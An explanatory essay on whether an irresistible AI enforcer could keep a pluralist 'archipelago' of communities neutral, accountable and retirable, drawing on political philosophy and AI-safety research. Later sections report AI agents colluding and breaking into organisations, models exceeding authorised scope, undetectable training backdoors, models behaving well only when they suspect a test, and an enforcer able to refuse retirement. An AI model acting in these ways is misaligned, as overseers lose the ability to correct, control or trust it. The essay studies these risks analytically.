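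- Consent means little when other people's choices settle the matter. If everyone else accepts an arrangement and Miriam has to live with its effects anyway, her acceptance shows only that she would rather have the benefits than go without.
- Staying counts as consent only if there is somewhere decent to go, and a choice between awful rulers gives authority to neither. Even one good alternative would leave a problem, because bad rulers could point to it as their excuse while it bore the costs of governing responsibly.
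- Exit protects people from interference, but they also have a claim to collective self-determination, meaning a share of real power over the terms on which they live together. Someone who offers them terms to take or leave gives them no such share.

The last reason is the most important here, because it would still apply if moving were free and every town were pleasant. But it has a consequence that an archipelago's supporters can't accept. If every community needs collective self-determination, Bethel must give its members real power over the elders, and one of the oldest ways of life in the valley becomes illegitimate. The archipelago's supporters can reply that people also determine their own lives when they join a town because the elders rule it. This reply is fair for converts who knew the terms but weak for people born there. It fails for the framework itself, because nobody chose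 to join that framework over another.

Lazar thinks authority requires that people be able to resist it. If people can oppose their rulers without suffering greatly for it and choose not to, their restraint implies some endorsement. Bethel's two hundred quiet years would therefore be evidence of consent only if its people could have objected with some effect.

### Would this be permanent disempowerment?

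Writers on AI risk often list humanity's permanent disempowerment alongside extinction as an outcome to avoid. A peaceful archipelago counts as disempowerment under only some of their definitions.

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the common idea of loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. By this definition, people have lost control of an enforcer that no procedure could change or retire, however well it behaves and even if they gave up control on purpose. The major powers could retire the night-watchman AI by consensus, but it would be strong enough to refuse, so their control would depend on its willingness to step down. Anyone who thinks a kind master is still a master will doubt that this is control.

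Losing control need not be a catastrophe. In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the premise that AI will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity from the premise that this would be an existential catastrophe. He thought the second very likely if the first came true, but he had in mind AIs that seized power against their makers' intentions. An enforcer that people had chosen, and that treated them well, might disempower them without this being an existential catastrophe.

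Other definitions concern lost potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen while everyone is alive and comfortable. On this view, whether the framework is a catastrophe depends on how much it limits what people can become. Tegmark's Gatekeeper might count as one because it holds back technology for ever. An archipelago that let its members keep learning, growing and revising the framework might lose very little of that potential.

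*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay, measures humanity's lost potential by the physical resources it is denied. Its author expects AIs to keep humanity alive and well on a tiny share of the universe's resources, much as people would probably spare a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so took few resources and was safe. About four billion galaxies are within reach, and a humanity confined to one star could never become comparable to the AIs in charge. The essay does not treat government by a superintelligence as disempowerment in itself, and assumes that any human future will have it. It argues that a superintelligence could govern people as the laws of physics do, completely but without overriding their will. By this measure, the archipelago would be disempowered if the enforcer kept the galaxies for itself, but not if it held them in trust for the communities.

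The comparison with physics has the same problem as *Free to Optimize*. It is most convincing when the enforcer only maintains general conditions, and much less so when the enforcer has to decide whose oath is binding. The measure also leaves out institutions, since people could own half the universe and have no say in the rules for using it.

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about the world are false, her judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against them. The definition was made for studying conversations with chatbots, but applied to the valley, it shifts attention from the enforcer to the communities. A Bethel that used AI tutors to make sure no child ever doubted would disempower its members more than an enforcer that only kept the gate open would. An enforcer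 that stopped the tutors might empower Bethel's children while reducing its council's power.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces these people, institutions lose a reason to respond to them, and this loss of influence may become irreversible even if no AI ever seizes power. An enforcer that needs no guards or taxes is an extreme case. People would have no influence over the framework from the first day, unless the communities had a vote that the enforcer was bound to follow.

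Whether people rule themselves inside a community depends on whether the community needs their work. As long as Bethel needs its own farmers, teachers and nurses, its elders have a practical reason to listen to them. If the AI also supplied the food, lessons and medicine, as Tegmark's benevolent dictator does, the elders would still be fed even if half the town left. Fallow's members might still vote at every meeting, but they could no longer put pressure on anyone by refusing to milk the cows.

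## Could an AI be kept neutral and within its mandate?

An AI enforcer wouldn't need anyone's work, so people couldn't easily pressure it later by refusing to work. Its founders would therefore have to get both the AI and the rules around it right at the start. Bethel, Fallow and Port Mercer would each want to know that the AI won't favour the other two and will do only what its mandate allows.

### Neutral in aims, in treatment or in effects

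Philosophers usually judge whether a state is neutral between ways of life by its intentions or its effects. Patten's 2012 article *Liberal Neutrality* adds neutrality of treatment as a third standard. An enforcer's intentions are neutral if it never aims to make one way of life more or less successful. Its treatment is neutral if it helps or hinders rival ways of life equally. Its effects are neutral if its policies don't improve any way of life's position relative to its rivals, or if it compensates for any such change.

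Having neutral aims is too weak a test of neutrality. A government that doesn't care which religion is true might still make the largest church official, to strengthen its own authority and keep public order. Members of the other churches would hardly consider this neutral.

An AI cannot be neutral in its effects. Even basic freedoms affect communities unequally, as Patten notes, because dull and unpopular ways of life keep fewer people once everyone may leave. UniGov's list of communities has the same problem on a small scale. In Slate Star Codex, Alexander puts the capital first and calls it an "inoffensive, neutral option". If 1,000 young people left home each year and one in twenty picked the first community listed, the capital would gain 50 residents a year from its position alone.

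Changing the order only changes who gains. An alphabetical list helps Bethel. A random order gives each community the same chance of coming first, but if 200 of 300 communities are religious, a religious one will come first two times in three. Without a list, young people would probably choose places they already knew, which would favour large towns and near neighbours. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) found a similar effect in Californian elections. Coming first on the ballot helped every kind of candidate in primaries, but in general elections it clearly helped only minor-party candidates and candidates for nonpartisan offices. Order seems to matter most to people who know little about the options, such as a child who has never left Bethel.

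The capital can't be neutral either, because its shops must open or close on the Sabbath and its schools must teach in some language. It might seem bland to someone from Port Mercer and godless to someone from Bethel.

Equal treatment is easier to achieve. UniGov could let each community write one page of the list, and shuffle the pages for every child. Patten's example is a public field that any team may book. If hundreds of people want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, the cricketers may never get to play, but the rule still treats both sports alike. Similarly, Port Mercer might fill its page with better pictures than Bethel could, but UniGov would still have treated them equally.

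Patten bases this neutrality on people's fair opportunity to live by the values they actually hold, and he does not claim that this basis is itself neutral. He therefore denies neutral treatment to any way of life that would take this opportunity from others. An enforcer could follow him by treating Bethel's worship exactly as it treats Port Mercer's commerce, while giving no weight to the elders' wish to keep Miriam. The elders may reject the value that justifies this, and the enforcer could then tell them only that it applies the same rule to everyone.

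### How neutral are current models?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI has no neutral position to take. A moderate answer is also a political position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Training data and the people who rate a model's answers add further biases. The paper therefore proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality. In a single answer, an AI can refuse, avoid the question, present every reasonable view, or label the answer's bias. A whole system can answer everyone alike, match each user's leaning, or disclose its general bias. The eighth way is to have many AI systems that differ from one another.

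Most of these suit a chatbot better than an enforcer. A chatbot's user can look elsewhere if it refuses to discuss abortion, but if the enforcer refuses to rule on whether Nora owes Fallow for her training, the stronger side wins by default. The enforcer also can't just list every reasonable view, because Nora has to either pay or not pay. Answering everyone alike is the most useful of the eight for an enforcer. Fisher and colleagues write this as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that a model M should give about the same answer to question x whether it comes with information K or L. The enforcer should reach the same ruling on Nora's claim if it swaps the names of Fallow and Port Mercer.

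AI companies test their models for political even-handedness, which is close to the neutrality an enforcing AI would need. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches one topic from opposite political sides, for example by asking a model to argue for Democratic health policy and then for Republican health policy. A model would score low if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. The developers have since replaced all six models.

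Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so the grades may have been biased. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. But graders can agree because they miss the same things. The two models also sometimes differed about what counts as fair. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

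OpenAI built a different test, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics and five kinds of bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was less biased than any of the company's earlier models. Both companies may be right, since Anthropic compared GPT-5 with rival models and OpenAI compared it with its predecessors. Both had commercial and political reasons to look neutral. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic again promised balanced answers ahead of the US midterm elections.

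Independent researchers have found more bias by asking the public. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most of the models leaned left, and asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived lean. A perceived lean isn't proof of bias, because an accurate answer can favour one party. But an enforcer also has to be acceptable to people who suspect it of bias, and a good score on its maker's own tests would probably not reassure them.

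These tests are fairly weak evidence of how an enforcer would rule. Anthropic's covers only American politics and single replies to short prompts, and its headline score doesn't show which side the uneven answers favoured, which matters a great deal. An enforcer that handled 5 per cent of claims unevenly would score 95 even if every error went against communes. Fallow might then slowly fail, whereas with random errors each community would win some claims and lose others.

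The tests also leave their categories unexamined. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) uses the term "ontological flattening" for a system's turning a disputed idea into a fixed category that the people affected cannot challenge. One of its cases is a project on images of public spaces, in which people from 30 community organisations came up with 634 concepts. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, such as comfort and safety, and majority votes then turned the participants' judgments into preferences between pairs of images. Many comparisons still came out neutral, which may have meant that a participant was torn, couldn't tell from a picture, or rejected the choice.

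An enforcer would do something similar to Nora if its form had boxes for "debt" and "gift" but none for Fallow's lifelong exchange. It could fill in the form impartially and still impose Port Mercer's view of what people owe each other. Mushkani accepts that every system has to simplify, but asks that it record disagreement and let the people affected appeal against the categories themselves, so keeping an AI neutral depends partly on institutions outside it.

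### A mandate that everyone can check

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that the major powers inspect the AI's training as well as agree on its duties. The author thinks it is realistic to expect something about half as good as full transparency, where each power mostly but not entirely trusts the process.

This would stop one power from secretly building an AI that serves its own interests and presenting it as neutral. It has to include observing the training, because inspecting the finished AI may not be enough. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, on standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer of certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. Even when training is honest and fully observed, observers can see only what the trainers rewarded. The AI may have learned a slightly different rule from the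 one intended that earned the same rewards.

The watchman must also keep improving itself, so the powers would have to inspect every new version. After a few rounds they would be checking a system that no human understands, probably with tools that the previous version designed.

A short mandate is easier to check and to agree on. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which countries let in because it deals only with nuclear technology. The essay argues that if activists used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, the result would be "not a feminist Iran but a nuclear Iran". But the agency depends on cooperation, and the essay concedes that powerful countries can ignore it. An enforcer that nobody could ignore would keep its access even if it took on extra tasks, so it would lack the agency's main reason to keep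 its mandate narrow.

### Dividing the enforcer

The night-watchman proposal also suggests copying the separation of powers. One AI would decide what keeping the peace requires, a second would check that this is within the mandate, and a third would act. If the first exceeds the mandate in 1 case in 100, the second misses 1 in 100 of those errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, then 1 case in 10,000 gets through. If the second shares half of the first's misreadings of the mandate, about 1 in 200 gets through, fifty times as many. AIs that learned from similar data could easily share misreadings, so different teams should build them in different ways.

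Separate AIs might also cooperate when they shouldn't. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows that AI agents can act together in ways their developer never intended. It doesn't prove that a checker would collude, because nobody had designed those agents to check one another. And if the third AI controls all the weapons, the other two can't force it to accept a refusal.

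Rival enforcers could each have weapons. In one version of the proposal, meant for a world where China and the United States can't agree to trust a single system, a Chinese watchman oversees the United States and its allies while an American one oversees everybody else. The proposal leaves open what happens when the two disagree, for example if the American watchman moves to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one moves to stop the American one. Deadlock would hurt Miriam too, because her gate stays locked until the enforcers agree. A third enforcer could break ties, but then any two could join forces against the other or against the communities.

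One commenter on the proposal would give each watchman its own territory and let people move between them. That would restore some of the competition that a single framework lacks, since people could leave a bad enforcer as well as a bad town. The commenter sees an advantage in some watchmen being lax about AI development. But if a weapon can kill everyone, a single lax territory endangers all the others, so this version is much better suited to disputes about property and schooling than to preventing plagues.

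### Who interprets, amends and retires it?

The night-watchman proposal suggests sending unclear cases to a panel of humans, AIs, or humans with AI help, much like a court. This would take away the enforcer's power to rule on its own limits, but it would be slow. If the enforcer settled 1,000 claims a day and the panel could hear three, the panel would review 0.3 per cent of them. It could hear appeals and a random sample, which might be enough to catch a systematic bias but not most individual mistakes. The panel would also depend on the enforcer for evidence, and a superintelligence that chose which facts to show it could probably get the ruling it wanted.

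The author's alternative is to have the AI work out what the world's powers would agree to in a fair bargain, weighted by how much power each has. That might keep the strong from rebelling, but it would be a poor way to interpret a right meant to protect the weak. In the valley, Port Mercer's wealth would give it a say in what Fallow owes a departing electrician.

Changing or retiring the watchman would require a consensus of major powers, which is meant to be hard to reach. The author compares a rule that names today's powers to an old treaty that still gave the Vatican great power. A demanding rule protects the right of exit against a temporary majority of elders, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. If each of five powers has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a sensible correction, and they decide independently, all five accept it 59 per cent of the time. With twenty powers, the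 figure is 12 per cent. A power that profits from the mistake can also sell its vote.

An expiry date would put the burden on those who wanted to keep the enforcer, because it would stop unless the communities renewed its mandate. But a community that wanted to trap its members could threaten to block renewal. The valley might also have no guards left who could take over. To be able to retire the enforcer, the communities would have to keep training inspectors and judges they hardly ever used, and few taxpayers would want to pay for that.

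A right to secede lets a single community leave without persuading the rest. Bethel, for example, could leave if the enforcer began rewriting its scripture lessons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that constitutions should generally not include such a right, because members would use the threat of leaving to extract concessions. The philosopher Allen Buchanan would mostly reserve secession for groups that have suffered serious injustice, which limits such threats but requires a judge to decide what counts as serious. The Supreme Court of Canada took a position between these in its 1998 opinion on Quebec. It found no right to leave unilaterally, but held that a clear majority for secession on a clear question would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate.

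None of these rules protects the children who would grow up in an independent Bethel. A better compromise might let Bethel transfer to another enforcer that also guarantees exit. Bethel could then escape an abusive enforcer but could not stop its residents from leaving. This requires at least two enforcers, each willing to let the other take over a community, and it would not help if both abused their power in the same way.

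### What happens when nobody can resist

Someone has to uphold all these rules. In "Self-Enforcing Federalism" (2005), the political scientists Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast ask how a federation can last when no outside power enforces its constitution. It can fail because the centre overpowers the members, or because the members stop contributing and cooperating. Strengthening the centre helps keep members contributing and cooperating, but also increases the danger that it will overpower them. In their account, members restrain the centre by being ready to resist it together, and a constitution helps them agree on which acts call for resistance.

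Suppose the valley's human guards start seizing Fallow's harvest, but must back down if two settlements stop paying them. Refusing to pay costs Bethel 1, and its own harvest is worth 9. If Bethel keeps paying, Fallow and Port Mercer may do the same when the guards come for Bethel's harvest. So Bethel gains by refusing if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that continuing to pay will later cost it a harvest. It also has to believe that Port Mercer or Fallow will refuse too, since refusing alone achieves nothing. A clear rule against seizing harvests gives each settlement a reason to expect the others to refuse.

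Against an irresistible enforcer, a settlement that refuses loses 1 and achieves nothing, even if all the others refuse too. No settlement would refuse, and the enforcer would know that. Such an enforcer completely solves the second problem, because no member can shirk, but only its own restraint can solve the first.

A weaker enforcer might avoid this. If Port Mercer had a strength of 5, Bethel 2 and Fallow 1, an enforcer with a strength of 6 could stop any one of them from attacking a neighbour or locking its residents in, but would lose to all three together. Even then, Bethel and Fallow couldn't resist without Port Mercer, so the enforcer could exploit them both as long as it kept Port Mercer happy. If the enforcer were a superintelligence, the balance probably wouldn't last, because it would have to keep improving to stay ahead of rival AIs.

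The communities could instead keep control of something the enforcer needs, such as its power stations. In a similar version of the night-watchman proposal, countries won't give the AI enough force to defeat them, and it keeps the peace by diplomacy. People could still refuse that AI's demands, but an invader could too.

### Locking in a guard against lock-in

To stop anyone else from permanently determining the future, the enforcing AI has to be extremely hard to overthrow, corrupt or reprogram. But these qualities would also make its own rule permanent if something went wrong.

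In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain why an AI's rule could outlast any regime in history. Human regimes change because rulers die, successors want different things, and rivals defeat them. An institution run by AI could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and correct errors, as computers already do with files. If an AI drifted from those goals, the institution could restore an earlier version, and it could consult preserved minds about unclear instructions. The paper argues that if no rival could challenge it, such an institution could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This is a claim about what is technically feasible, not a prediction. MacAskill's "Persistent Path-Dependence" (2025) adds that people may soon face several choices with results that could last indefinitely, including who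 gets the resources of space.

One reply is that the AI enforcer locks in a procedure and leaves the results open. This helps if the procedure keeps working. A community could change its laws on debt, schooling and worship as often as it liked under a framework that only kept the peace and counted votes honestly. But the procedure also determines who can vote and who can block changes. If the framework requires consensus among the founding communities, their privileges may last as long as the enforcer does.

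How long the enforcer stays in power matters as much as how it is designed. Suppose the amendment procedure has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of breaking permanently. It then has a 95 per cent chance of surviving 50 years, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. If the valley without an enforcer had a 1 in 100 chance each year of falling to a permanent dictator, it would have only a 61 per cent chance of staying free for 50 years. On these invented figures, the enforcer is worth the risk for a few decades, but the case for it weakens the longer it stays. Nobody knows the real figures, and an enforcer's reports on its own reliability would be hard to trust.

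Some readers of the proposal would reject the bet. One calls a global monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and would rather speed up defensive technologies that make the monopoly less necessary. That avoids the paradox if defence can keep pace with attack, but otherwise it leaves the valley unsafe and without an enforcer.

### Do AI systems stay within their authority?

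The enforcer's makers could try to build respect for limits into the AI itself. In "Law-Following AI" (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents should refuse to break a core set of laws even when their owners order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals but indifferent to the law, especially in government, where AI agents could replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse illegal orders. They think the law can place duties on an AI without treating it as a person with rights.

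An enforcer built this way would treat the framework as binding law, so it would refuse if Port Mercer's engineers told it to seize Fallow's dairy. That is an improvement on an AI that obeys whoever holds the password. However, the idea works best in a country with courts whose judgments the AI can read, predict and obey. If the enforcer is itself the highest court, it would be following its own reading of the law. It would also follow a bad law that had been passed correctly.

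Incidents in 2026 suggest that developers can't yet make AI systems respect limits reliably. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI later shelved a planned release after its model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These incidents are a poor guide to how an AI enforcer would behave. The break-ins happened in evaluations that asked models to hack things, which reveal little about how an AI would treat a farming town. Incidents also make news, while the many tasks in which a model did only what it was told do not. And most designs for an AI enforcer assume that researchers will have solved alignment first, so failures in 2026 don't refute them. But the failures do undermine the hope that models will come to respect limits as they become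 more capable, since the models involved were among the most capable of their time.

OpenAI could also shelve its model, because people still controlled the computers. A community that found the same fault in an irresistible enforcer would not have that option, so the developers would need to find it beforehand. If they ran 10,000 tests and saw no violation, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate was below about 3 in 10,000. An enforcer that makes a million decisions a year could still exceed its mandate up to about 300 times a year.

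Testing the AI assumes that it behaves the same way outside the tests. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. An AI that wanted to stay in charge could behave well whenever it suspected a test. The founders could first give it real authority over one small valley, with people ready to switch it off, and extend its reach over decades. They would learn a lot about how it rules under that oversight, but they could not safely test how it rules once no one can stop it.
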